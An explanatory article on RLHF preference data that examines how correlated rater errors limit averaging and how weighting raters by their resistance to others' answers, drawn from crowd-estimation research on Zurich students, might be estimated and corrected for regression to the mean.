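# Weighting human raters by how far other people's answers sway them

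## Preference labels and why raters' independence matters

Developers of language models use human judgments to train models towards answers people prefer and to find out which of several models people prefer. In both cases, people called raters (annotators or labellers in much of the literature) read two answers to the same question and record which is better. Raters make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to ask several of them or to collect enough judgments for the mistakes to cancel. This works only to the extent that the mistakes are independent. A rater who marks an answer as better because a colleague did adds a label to the dataset but little information.

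One possible response is to measure how much each person changes their answer after seeing other people's, and to give more weight to those who change least. The idea comes from research on crowd estimation, in which groups guess quantities such as the length of a border. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) used it to improve group estimates. Nobody appears to have tested it on human judgments of model outputs.

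### From two answers to a reward

A preference label records which of two model outputs a rater judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label doesn't show whether the rater knew the facts or had seen anyone else's opinion first.

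Some projects collect more detail. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses. They used a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and justified each rating in a sentence or two. Developers often discard such gradations before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes projects that collected judgments on an eight-step scale but reduced them to binary labels.

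A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give each output a score. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects the scores to the labels:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training infers the scores from raters' labels by adjusting the model's parameters to maximize the product of the probabilities that the formula assigns to those labels. If raters chose A over B three times in four, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is about 1.1.

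Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between reward scores have meaning, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The fit therefore has no outside standard that would reveal a bias shared by all the labels. The basic formula also has no term for the rater. It assumes that everybody shares one preference mechanism and that disagreement is therefore chance variation. Multiplying the probabilities treats each label as independent evidence.

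The developer then trains the language model to produce high-reward answers, penalizing it for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula to the same labels, so it is subject to the same errors.

Evaluation uses nearly the same method. On the public platform Arena, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes it, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and learns the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names removes one obvious source of influence, but others remain. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to French-language votes from Compar:IA, a similar platform that the French government runs. An answer with more bold text had 11% higher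 odds of winning per standard deviation of difference, after they accounted for the model, the length and several features of the language. Adjusting for all these features together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. It is unclear whether voters are biased toward bold text or whether bold text goes along with better answers. If it is a bias that most voters share, more votes won't remove it. The study's main error margins also treat every vote as independent, so they cannot account for one person voting many times.

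### What averaging removes

Suppose n raters score the same item. Each score is the true value, plus a bias b that all the raters share, plus an individual error with variance s². If the individual errors are independent, the variance of the average is s²/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

Now let the errors of any two raters correlate at c. The sum of n errors has n variances of size s² and n(n − 1) covariances of size c·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

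c·s² + (1 − c)·s²/n

The second part shrinks as more raters join but the first does not, so the variance never falls below c·s². *Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of independent raters, n / (1 + (n − 1)c), which stays below 1/c however many raters take part. These expressions don't include the bias b, because variance measures scatter and a shared bias shifts everyone's answers together.

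In this example, s² = 1, c = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the average squared error, which equals the variance plus the squared bias. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) uses this error as its measure of accuracy.

| Raters | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if c = 0.2 | Effective number of raters | Average squared error with c = 0.2 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
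| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 0.46 |

Going from five raters to a hundred multiplies the cost by twenty and buys the equivalent of two more independent people.

Nobody has directly measured c among the raters who supply preference labels, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). If c were 0.1 within groups of 200 raters who work under the same conditions, 1,000 raters would provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones, by the paper's calculation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models acting as judges. The average was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes, but it would be a mistake to apply that result to people.

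A bias that raters share does harm in a different way, by distorting the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show this with a calculation about stressed raters. Suppose raters would split evenly between two answers, but a fifth of the labels come from conditions that raise the chance of choosing one of them by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer becomes 53%, and the fitted reward gap becomes 0.12 instead of zero. That gap is tiny for one pair, but it recurs for every pair of the same kind, and later training pushes the model towards whatever earns the extra reward. More labels only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. This is a calculation, not a measurement, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

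It also suggests which correlated errors a reward model can tolerate. If raters follow each other on single items, sometimes towards the longer answer and sometimes towards the shorter one, the project wastes money on redundant labels, but the errors still tend to cancel across thousands of items, unlike errors that are in the same direction whenever an answer is long, confident or flattering.

Raters can share errors without ever seeing each other's answers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, and the students knew this, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes missed even more as the group grew from one student to seven. A majority vote amplifies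 whatever individuals do more often than not, so it helps only when they are right more than half the time. This was the case in the less extreme conditions, where the group did better than the typical individual. A method that looks for raters swayed by others could easily overlook an error like this one, because it came from the students' shared circumstances.

Checks on agreement do not catch shared errors. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the rest. If four raters believe the same confident falsehood and a fifth notices it, this rule discards the fifth. The filtering is part of the reason agreement in the finished dataset is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Employers may also shape their raters' answers. Raters from one contractor gave mostly firm judgments while those from another hedged. Wang and colleagues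 suspect that the first contractor may have trained its staff to be decisive, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

How much raters' independence matters depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. The case for independence is strongest when labels are evidence. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, a rater who absorbs the designers' views is doing the job well. If raters have authority because they represent the public, discounting those who listen to others needs some justification besides accuracy.

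### Anchoring, herding and learning

For the question about the South African president, a hypothetical rater using the six-step scale would score the pair −2 on her own, favouring "Jacob Zuma" because that answer is short and she has not followed the news. If the dataset records +1 instead, this could have happened in at least three ways.

The rater's form may have opened with a score of +2 already filled in, and she may have read both answers with that number in view and adjusted it down a little. This is anchoring, a pull towards a value or suggestion that a person sees before giving their own answer. It can happen even when the number reflects nobody's judgment. Machine suggestions can have a related effect. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that annotators had a weak tendency to leave errors in such suggestions uncorrected.

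Or she may have entered −2, seen that four colleagues had given +2 on average, and changed her score to +1 without rereading anything, perhaps because she did not want to stand out. This is herding, which means moving towards other people's answers simply because others gave them.

She may instead have seen the same four scores, wondered what she had missed, and looked it up, finding that Zuma had left office in 2018. She then changed her score to +1, and would have gone a point or so higher if the better answer had been less wordy. In this case, her colleagues' scores led her to learn something true.

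The final label is the same in all three cases. A project can separate anchoring from the other two by storing two answers from each rater about the same item: a first answer, given before the rater sees anyone else's, and a revised answer, given afterwards. The anchored rater never gave an answer free of the suggestion. Herding and learning still look identical. In both, the rater started at −2, saw +2 and ended at +1, so she moved three quarters of the way. That fraction is her social weight, which measures how far she moved but not why. Telling herding from learning would take a further test, such as having her rate a new pair that depends on the same fact, without seeing her colleagues' scores. Her rating should reflect that fact if she learned it, but not if she merely copied her colleagues.

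Even with such a test, the border is blurry because other people's answers are also evidence. If a rater's colleagues are usually right, it is sensible for her to move towards their answers even without looking anything up. In the estimation experiments of *Crowd control*, people gave more weight to others' estimates when these were higher than their own, which partly offset a general tendency to guess too low. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their experimental design, but it is some evidence that people don't follow others blindly.

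Raters who learn from each other's answers can still lose their independence as a group. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* uses a model of estimation to predict that sharing answers improves individuals' accuracy much more than the group's. This makes sense because somebody far from the average gains by moving towards it, while the average may hardly move. Revised answers might therefore be a reasonable choice for a project that takes one label per item, but a project that averages several labels has more reason to keep raters' first answers.

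The president example is also easier than many real comparisons, because its answer can be looked up. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that on ambiguous or value-laden questions, raters often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the context makes salient. A colleague's score could then become part of the preference, and it is hard to say what the rater would have answered without it, or whether that answer would have been better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues propose checking whether raters answer consistently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the choice of whose labels to count can change the result a good deal. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead weights each comparison by how likely its label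 is to reflect the true preference. Neither approach uses a rater's response to other people's answers, which Madirolas and de Polavieja measured.

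## How the original method finds people who resist influence

Madirolas and de Polavieja reanalysed data from an earlier experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), in which 144 students in Zurich estimated facts about Switzerland. The data suited them because every student answered each question first alone and then again, usually after learning what others had said.

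### The Zurich experiment

The students worked in 12 groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle without a phone or internet access. They estimated Switzerland's population density, the length of its border with Italy, the number of inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006, and the official counts of murders, rapes and assaults for that year. Each question ran for five rounds. For two of the six questions, group members learned nothing about each other's answers between rounds, as a control. For another two, they saw the arithmetic mean of the group's 12 answers. For the last two, they saw the latest 12 answers and a chart of how each member's answers had changed. The conditions rotated, so four groups (48 people) answered each question in each condition.

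In every round, students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an answer within 10% of the truth, half of that for one within 20%, and a quarter for one within 40%. They learned the true value only after the fifth round. These payments gave them a reason to use other people's answers as evidence but little reason to conform, since agreeing with the group earned nothing. Some may have conformed anyway. Lorenz and colleagues removed four absurdly large answers that students seem to have entered for fun, for instance to see how far the mean would jump.

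Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence made the answers more alike without making the group noticeably more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) narrowed that conclusion in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect on a crowd depends on both the distribution of its first answers and how centralized the network between its members is. Madirolas and de Polavieja took the convergence as given and looked for a way to use it, because if most people drift towards a wrong answer, those who keep their first answers may be worth finding.

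### From two answers to a social weight

People who guess an unfamiliar quantity often get its order of magnitude wrong. Most answers in the Zurich data were too low and a few were enormous. The true number of assaults was 9,272, but the arithmetic mean of the first answers was 135,051.

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios become equal distances, so 100 is as far from 300 as 300 is from 900. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean. For guesses of 100, 300 and 900, it is 300, while the arithmetic mean is 433. Lorenz and colleagues found that the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in only 21.3% of cases. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer in 77.1%.

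Let y₁ be the logarithm of a person's first answer, y₂ the logarithm of the revised answer, and m the logarithm of the group value. Madirolas and de Polavieja's revision rule is

y₂ = (1 − w)·y₁ + w·m

where w is the social weight. For people who saw all the answers, the group value is their geometric mean. For people who saw only the arithmetic mean, it is the number on their screen. Rearranging gives the weight for one person on one question:

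w = (y₂ − y₁) / (m − y₁)

Suppose a student first estimates that the border is 200 km long, the group value is 302 km, and she revises to 250 km. In natural logarithms the three numbers are 5.298, 5.710 and 5.521, so her weight is w = 0.223 / 0.412, or about 0.54. Any other logarithm base gives the same result, but using kilometres directly would give 50 / 102, or about 0.49. With logarithms, her weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 200 km, 1 if she had adopted 302 km, 1.36 if she had overshot to 350 km, and −0.26 if she had moved away from the group to 180 km.

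Madirolas and de Polavieja first checked the rule on the crowd as a whole. Their model predicts that when people see all the answers, the average logarithm stays the same and the spread narrows to √(1 − w) of its former size, where w is the weight people give to others' answers. The average did not change significantly, and the narrowing implied a weight of 0.53. They then applied this weight to the groups that had seen only the arithmetic mean. That mean usually lies above most people's answers, so the model predicts that answers shift upward by about 0.39 standard deviations and that the spread narrows to 0.68 of its former size. Both predictions matched the data well. This is the best-supported part of the work, because the model predicted the results in one condition using a weight estimated from another. In the control groups, neither the average nor the spread changed significantly,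 so repetition alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The narrowing of the crowd can't show whether people differ in how far they move toward the group value, so one has to compute each person's weight. The spread would fall to roughly 0.68 of its former size if 47% of people stayed put and 53% adopted the group value outright, but also if everybody moved about a third of the way. Reading 0.53 as the weight of a typical person would be a mistake, because if everybody moved exactly 53% of the way, the spread would fall to 0.47 of its former size.

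### How much people differ

The individual weights clustered near 0 and near 1. Other people fell in between, a few overshot the group value, and a few moved away from it. To make the distribution's structure visible, Madirolas and de Polavieja smoothed it less than the standard formula recommends, so the curve's exact shape is somewhat uncertain.

Later experiments have reproduced the peak at 0 better than the peak at 1. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, 216 people answered 42 estimation questions, and the researchers computed the same kind of weight. Many people kept their first answer, but almost nobody adopted the group value exactly. Few people who see a list of answers can work out the geometric mean in their heads, but copying was just as rare when the screen displayed the mean. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and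 others' confidence in social information use*, showed people one other person's estimate at a time. In their two experiments, participants kept their first answer in 19% and 30% of rounds and copied the other person in 9% and 8%. The average weights, 0.37 and 0.30, were well below the Zurich figure. The method needs only the people near 0, so it does not depend much on the peak at 1.

The weight also depends on what people see. In the experiment with 42 questions, participants moved further towards an average than towards the list of answers behind it, and further still when the average summarized more answers. Weights from different kinds of display therefore aren't directly comparable.

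Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, had already drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same Zurich data. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the answers of the groups that saw the arithmetic mean, relating how far people moved to how far they had been from that mean. The slopes ranged from 0.27 to 0.97, and distance was a highly significant predictor for every question. They concluded from this that differences between people play no role in how they revise. That doesn't follow, because a line fitted to everyone's pooled answers estimates the average response. Its slope is the same whether everybody moves halfway or half the people move all the way and the other half don't move.

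### Choosing whom to keep

Once each person has a weight, researchers must decide which weights are low enough to count as resisting influence. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2014) first tried a falling cutoff on the border question in a short conference paper, *Wisdom of the Confident*. The 2015 paper develops this procedure and adds one based on clusters. Both procedures average only the first answers and use the revised answers only to compute the weights.

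The cutoff procedure starts with the whole crowd, whose geometric mean for the border was 302 km. It then removes people one at a time, starting with those whose weights are furthest from 0 in either direction, and recomputes the geometric mean of the remaining people's first answers. As the cutoff on |w| falls below 0.5, the mean climbs to nearly 800 km. It drops again at the lowest cutoffs, but few people are left by then.

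Madirolas and de Polavieja compared each of these subgroups with chance to decide which to trust. For a subgroup of n people, they drew 100,000 random sets of n answers from the whole crowd and counted how often a random set was at least as far from 302 km as the subgroup was. They counted the subgroup as significantly different if this happened less than 5% of the time. For the border question, the significant cutoffs ran from 0.06, which gave an estimate of 816 km, to 0.45, which gave 464 km.

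That range is wide, from 11% above the true 734 km to 37% below it, and there are several ways to reduce it to one number. The main variant averages over all significant cutoffs up to 0.5 and weights each by 0.05 − p, where p is the result of the chance comparison. A cutoff with p = 0.01 counts four times as much as one with p = 0.04. The weighted average is 714 km. Weighting all significant cutoffs equally gives 689 km. Taking only the most significant cutoff, which was 0.25 with p = 0.0002, gives 780 km.

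The clustering procedure first plots each person as a dot, with social weight on one axis and the logarithm of their first answer on the other. It smooths the dots to estimate how densely people are concentrated across the plot. It then keeps the people in areas where the density is at least half its maximum and fits two overlapping bell-shaped clusters to them. The centre of the low-weight cluster is the new estimate. The result depends somewhat on the resolution of the smoothing. Madirolas and de Polavieja tried four resolutions and got estimates between 422 and 512 km for the border. The high-weight cluster was much further off, with errors of around 70%.

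The original paper recommends trying the cutoff first, then clustering if the cutoff finds nothing. The population density question shows why both might be useful. A clear cluster of people with low weights gave answers close to the truth, but other people with low weights gave much lower answers, and the two groups cancelled out in the cutoff procedure's average.

Neither procedure uses the true answer or anyone's past record, which is much of the appeal. It also means the chance comparison can show only that resistant people differ from the crowd. Checking whether they differ in the right direction requires the true answer.

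### Results on the six questions

The table gives the outcome for all six questions. The cutoff column contains the main variant. The third column is the geometric mean of all 144 first answers, as reported by Lorenz and colleagues, and the fourth is the crowd value that Madirolas and de Polavieja used as their baseline. Their results table has no baseline for the two questions without a resistant subgroup.

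| Question | True value | All 144 first answers | Crowd in the 2015 analysis | Resistant people, by cutoff | Resistant people, by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border with Italy (km) | 734 | 338 (−54%) | 302 (−59%) | 714 (−2.7%) | 422 to 512 (−42% to −30%) |
| Rapes | 639 | 285 (−55%) | 257 (−60%) | 624 (−2.3%) | none |
| Assaults | 9,272 | 6,039 (−35%) | 3,685 (−60%) | 6,170 (−33%) | 7,699 (−17%) at three resolutions, 3,881 (−58%) at the finest |
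| Population density (per km²) | 184 | 132 (−28%) | 115 (−38%) | none | 171 to 177 (−7% to −4%) |
| Murders | 198 | 174 (−12%) | – | none | none |
| Growth of Zurich | 10,067 | 8,178 (−19%) | – | none | none |

For assaults, the three cutoff variants give 6,170, 5,984 and 7,037 in Madirolas and de Polavieja's table, but 6,654, 6,313 and 7,557 in their text. The figures here are from the table. The discrepancy doesn't change the comparison with their baseline, which is 60% too low.

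The choice of baseline matters more. Their crowd values are lower than those of Lorenz and colleagues on all four questions where both exist, probably because people in the control condition saw no social information and so have no social weight, which leaves a smaller crowd to analyse. The difference hardly affects the conclusion for the border and rape questions, but it does for the assault question. There, averaging the first answers of all 144 students gives 6,039, about as good as the 6,170 from the cutoff procedure. Only clustering or the single most significant cutoff clearly improves on that average.

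The gap may also have another cause. Lorenz and colleagues noticed that first answers varied more in the control condition than in the other two, mainly on the crime questions. They suggest that students who expected others to see their answers may have avoided standing out. If so, even first answers are not entirely free of social influence when people expect others to see them.

For the questions about murders and the growth of Zurich, the cutoff procedure found no significant subgroup, and the clustering plots showed no clear separation between people who resisted influence and people who didn't. The crowd was also least wrong on these two questions. The method therefore seems not to have helped where there was little error to correct. That failure is fairly harmless, but two questions are limited evidence.

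### Why not just ask people how confident they are?

Resistance to influence was only weakly related to the confidence people reported, although the 2014 paper's title treats it as an indirect measure of confidence. The Zurich students had rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6, so Madirolas and de Polavieja could compare those ratings with the students' social weights. The relationship was statistically significant, but declared confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in social weights (R² = 0.03), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. Most students declared low confidence, including most of those who then kept their original answers.

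Madirolas and de Polavieja also selected people by declared confidence, keeping only those above a rising threshold. No threshold produced a subgroup that differed significantly from the crowd on any of the six questions.

Gradassi and colleagues provide a recent check on the first of these results. Their participants counted animals in pictures or predicted how US states would vote in 2020, stated their confidence, and then saw another person's estimate and confidence. When the other person was unsure, confident participants had weights only 0.05 lower in the counting task and 0.03 lower in the election task. When the other person was confident, the differences grew to about 0.12 and 0.06. So people do move less when they feel sure, but a confidence rating is a poor substitute for measuring how much they move.

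### Two explanations for the improvement

The method works only if people who resist tend to be closer to the truth. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong*, a 2017 review, calls the approach "wisdom of the resistant" and gives the simplest rationale, which is that people with more accurate information are less uncertain, so other people's answers sway them less.

Madirolas and de Polavieja offer a more specific explanation for the border question, which they present as speculation. A straight line between the two ends of the border is 288 km long. Students who pictured that line would know it was a crude shortcut and readily accept a different number, while those who pictured the actual winding border would see that 300 km could not be right and ignore the group. The clusters fit this explanation reasonably well. First answers averaged 216 km (give or take 157)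 among people with high weights and 512 km (give or take 269) among people with low ones. They also tried a model in which everyone aims at the true value and only the noise in their guesses differs. It fit the data poorly, which suggests that different people were wrong in systematically different ways.

Another explanation is that the people who resist influence are mostly those who guessed high. As in *Crowd control*, people in the experiment with 42 questions followed others more when the others' estimates were higher than their own. Students who guessed high would therefore tend to move less than those who guessed low, and selecting people with low weights would favor high guesses. In a crowd that guesses too low, this improves the estimate even if the people selected know nothing special.

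All six Zurich crowds guessed too low, so the data can't separate the two explanations. The asymmetry probably can't account for the whole improvement, because people in the same experiments also gave more weight to the group when their own guesses were further from it, in either direction. The firmest resisters should therefore be fairly close to the group value, and it is hard to see how relying on them would move the estimate from 302 km to 714 km. But the asymmetry could well explain part of the shift, particularly why it was upwards every time.

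Testing the method on questions where the crowd guesses too high would help settle this. If resistant people are better informed, their answers should be lower than the crowd's and closer to the truth. If they are mostly people who guessed high, their answers should be higher than the crowd's, and the method would make the estimate worse.

### How strong the evidence is

Madirolas and de Polavieja used the border question to develop the method, so its success there is not a test. The same 144 students answered the other five questions, three of which were about Swiss crime figures. The method found a resistant subgroup on three of the five, and each time the subgroup's estimate was on the same side of the crowd's estimate as the true answer. This is mildly encouraging, because if resistance had nothing to do with accuracy, each subgroup would have had about an even chance of being on that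 side, and all three would be there about one time in eight.

The flexibility of the analysis weakens the evidence somewhat. Madirolas and de Polavieja used three variants of the cutoff procedure and four resolutions for clustering. All seven beat the crowd on the border question, which is reassuring. On the other questions, they sometimes set a variant aside after looking at the plot. For example, they judged clustering unsuitable for the question about rapes, and the finest resolution too fine for the one about assaults. These choices are sensible, but they made them when they already had the true answers. The chance comparison also applies its 5% threshold to each cutoff separately, so with many cutoffs to try, the chance that at least one passes by luck is higher than 5%. This doesn't threaten the border result, where the best cutoff had p = 0.0002, but it is more of a concern for the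 question about rapes, where only one subgroup passed.

The near-perfect hits are also partly luck. The cutoff procedure kept about a quarter of the people on average. At most 96 people saw social information on each question, so a typical subgroup had 24 members or fewer. First answers within a group typically differed from the group's centre by a factor of about four. If resistant people vary as much as everyone else, another 24 of them could easily give an estimate a third higher or a quarter lower. The low-weight cluster on the border question was tighter than that, so the true margin of error may be smaller. Even so, the method's errors on a new question will probably be larger than 2 or 3%.

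Data from new questions and new people, with the variant fixed in advance, would help most. Madirolas and de Polavieja had no such data. The 2017 review restates their result without adding any data. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) cites it alongside a later network experiment as evidence that more accurate people revise less, a claim that other researchers have since examined more directly. Largely different people resisted on different questions, which also matters for reuse.

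Adjodah, Chong and colleagues (2017) applied the formula to new data, though for another purpose, in *Large-Scale Experiment on the Importance of Social Learning and Unimodality*. They collected 17,420 predictions of financial prices from 2,037 students of online courses, who could revise their predictions after seeing a histogram of other people's. The researchers kept only predictions with weights between zero and some ceiling and compared the average prediction before and after revision. The higher the ceiling, the more the average improved. Someone with a weight of 0 gives the same answer twice and so can't improve, which means this result isn't evidence against listening to people who resist influence. The researchers didn't report how resistant people's first answers compared with those of the whole crowd, which would have tested the 2015 claim.

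Their later analysis of the experiment suggests that the best people to select depend on the task. In *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* (Adjodah, Leng and colleagues, 2021), the researchers chose subsets of predictions by how much people had learned from each other. The errors of more accurate subsets also varied more from round to round, so someone who wanted steady predictions would choose a different subset from someone who wanted the smallest average error. In the round that ended on the day of the Brexit vote, when markets were unusually uncertain, learning from others made predictions more accurate.

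## Estimating one rater's social weight from few and noisy revisions

Madirolas and de Polavieja computed a separate social weight for each person on each question, so every weight came from a single revision. One revision may be enough for improving a group's average, where some of the errors cancel, but it is too little to tell whether a particular rater tends to follow others, because people revise inconsistently and the formula for the weight magnifies the inconsistency.

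### How small errors become large ones

The weight is the distance a person moved divided by the gap between the group value and her first answer, m − y₁. If her revised answer is off by some error e, perhaps because she rounded it, the formula gives

w + e / (m − y₁)

instead of w. An error of 0.2 shifts the weight by 0.2 when the gap is 1, by 0.4 when the gap is 0.5, and by 2 when the gap is 0.1. In natural logarithms, a gap of 1 means that the group value is 2.7 times her first answer, while a gap of 0.1 means that it is about a tenth higher. The wildest weights therefore come from people who nearly agreed with the group to begin with.

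*Crowd control* gives an extreme example in which a first answer of 5 on the logarithmic scale, a group value of 5.001 and a revised answer of 5.1 produce a weight of 100, although the person hardly moved. The researchers dropped all weights below −1 or above 2, which removed about 5.3% of their data. Trimming extreme weights removes the absurd values but leaves many unreliable ones. For example, it can't remove a weight of 0.9 that could just as easily have been 0.1 because the gap between the first answer and the group value was tiny.

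### Movement without influence

Errors in the first answer push the estimated weight upwards. This can happen even if a rater ignores everyone else, as long as her answers vary a little each time. If her first answer happened to be unusually far from the group, her second will probably be closer because of regression to the mean, and she will seem to have moved towards the group.

Let u be her settled opinion on an item. Her first answer is u + e₁ and her second is u + e₂, where the errors are independent and have variance s². Her movement is e₂ − e₁ and her gap to the group value is (m − u) − e₁. Both contain −e₁, so they go up and down together even though she ignored the group. If one fits a line through zero to her movements and gaps over many items, its slope tends towards

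λ = s² / (D² + s²)

where D² is the average squared distance between her settled opinions and the group values. If her errors are typically half as large as that distance, λ is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. She appears to have a social weight of 0.2 when her true weight is 0.

Inconsistency also inflates the apparent weight of raters who do respond to the group. If a rater forms a fresh opinion and then moves a fraction w of the way towards the group value, her apparent weight is w + (1 − w)·λ. With λ = 0.2, a true weight of 0.3 would look like 0.44. Careless raters therefore resemble susceptible ones, and a project that discounted people with high apparent weights might be discounting them for inconsistency. That could still improve the labels, but it would have little to do with social influence.

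A repeat condition, in which raters answer some items twice without seeing anything in between, corrects this. The project knows which group value it would have shown, so it can fit the same line to these answers to estimate λ. The corrected weight is (apparent weight − λ) / (1 − λ), which in the example is (0.44 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.3.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, ran an experiment with only a repeat condition. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the researchers told them that a group rating was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. The students rated the faces again half an hour later, and the standard analysis found that they had conformed to the group ratings, even though they had not seen them. The computer had drawn each group rating within three points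 of the student's own, so a face rated 8 could only receive an equal or lower group rating. High ratings also tend to fall on repetition, so these drops could look like conformity. Once Yu and Chen accounted for the first rating, the coefficient for conformity fell from 0.082 to 0.005.

Some of the conformity in such experiments does seem to be real. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) had 54 women rate 180 faces twice on a six-point scale, and showed group ratings to only half of them. Ratings shifted towards the group ratings in both halves, but more among the women who had seen them. Among the others, a face that a woman had first rated one point above her own average dropped by 0.37 points the second time. The researchers subtracted this expected drop from the changes of the women who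 had seen the group ratings. The average conformity score, based on the correlation between the group's deviation and the change in rating, fell from 0.235 to 0.100, so more than half of the apparent conformity was regression to the mean.

The individual scores matter more for ranking raters. Corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at 0.80, so the correction changed the women's order somewhat as well as lowering the average. The corrected scores probably still contain some inconsistency, because the correction uses one slope for everybody. The slopes varied a little between women, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the corrected score of a woman who was less consistent than average would still count some of her inconsistency as conformity.

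*MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority* shows how much people waver. Participants rated the trustworthiness of faces, saw a group rating, and rated the faces again half an hour later. They moved towards the group in 46% of cases, repeated their rating in 28%, and moved away from the group in 26%, which few people would do on purpose.

The Zurich control groups can't show how much of this happened in the original data. The spread of their answers did not change significantly between rounds, but it would also have stayed the same if everyone had answered afresh each time with errors of the same size. The students answered each question five times in a row, so most of them probably remembered their earlier answers, which would have limited the problem. A rater who returns to an item a week later can't rely on memory in the same way.

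### Combining many items

The simplest improvement is to estimate one weight from all of a rater's revisions together. Write g for the gap on each item and r for the distance she moved. The least-squares estimate is

w = Σ(g·r) / Σ(g²)

This is an average of the item-by-item ratios, weighted by each item's squared gap. An item with a gap of 0.1 counts a hundredth as much as one with a gap of 1.

Suppose a rater's true weight is 0.3 and she revises three items with gaps of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Without error she would move 0.3, 0.15 and 0.03. If an error of 0.2 raises the last movement to 0.23, the three ratios of movement to gap are 0.3, 0.3 and 2.3, and their average is 0.97. The least-squares estimate is 0.398 / 1.26, or 0.32.

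The standard error of this estimate is the typical error in a revised answer divided by √Σ(g²). With a typical error of 0.2 and gaps (g) of 0.5, it is 0.18 after five items, 0.09 after 20 and 0.04 after 100. These figures assume that the first answers contain no error. Error in the first answers biases the estimate upward through regression to the mean, and adding items doesn't reduce that bias.

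Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend going further and fitting a single model to all raters and items. Psychologists who study how people take advice have mostly used the ratio, and Rebholz and colleagues argue that it causes several measurement problems. A poster by Rebholz (2023) sets out the alternative, which amounts to

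y₂ = (1 − w)·y₁ + w·m + error
w = overall average + rater effect + item effect

This model places the error in the revised answer, where it arises, and avoids dividing by a small gap. The item effect matters because some items make everyone more willing to take advice, and a rater who happened to get many of them would look susceptible if judged by her own revisions alone. Researchers can also add terms for known features of the rater or the advice. When Rebholz reanalysed an earlier experiment this way, experts gave advice less weight than laypeople did, and only laypeople gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. However, the model takes the first answer as given, so researchers still need a repeat condition to deal with regression to the mean.

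Mixed-effects models also shrink the rater effects. Shrinkage replaces a rater's own estimate with a compromise between that estimate and the average of all raters:

shrunken weight = R·(own estimate) + (1 − R)·(average)

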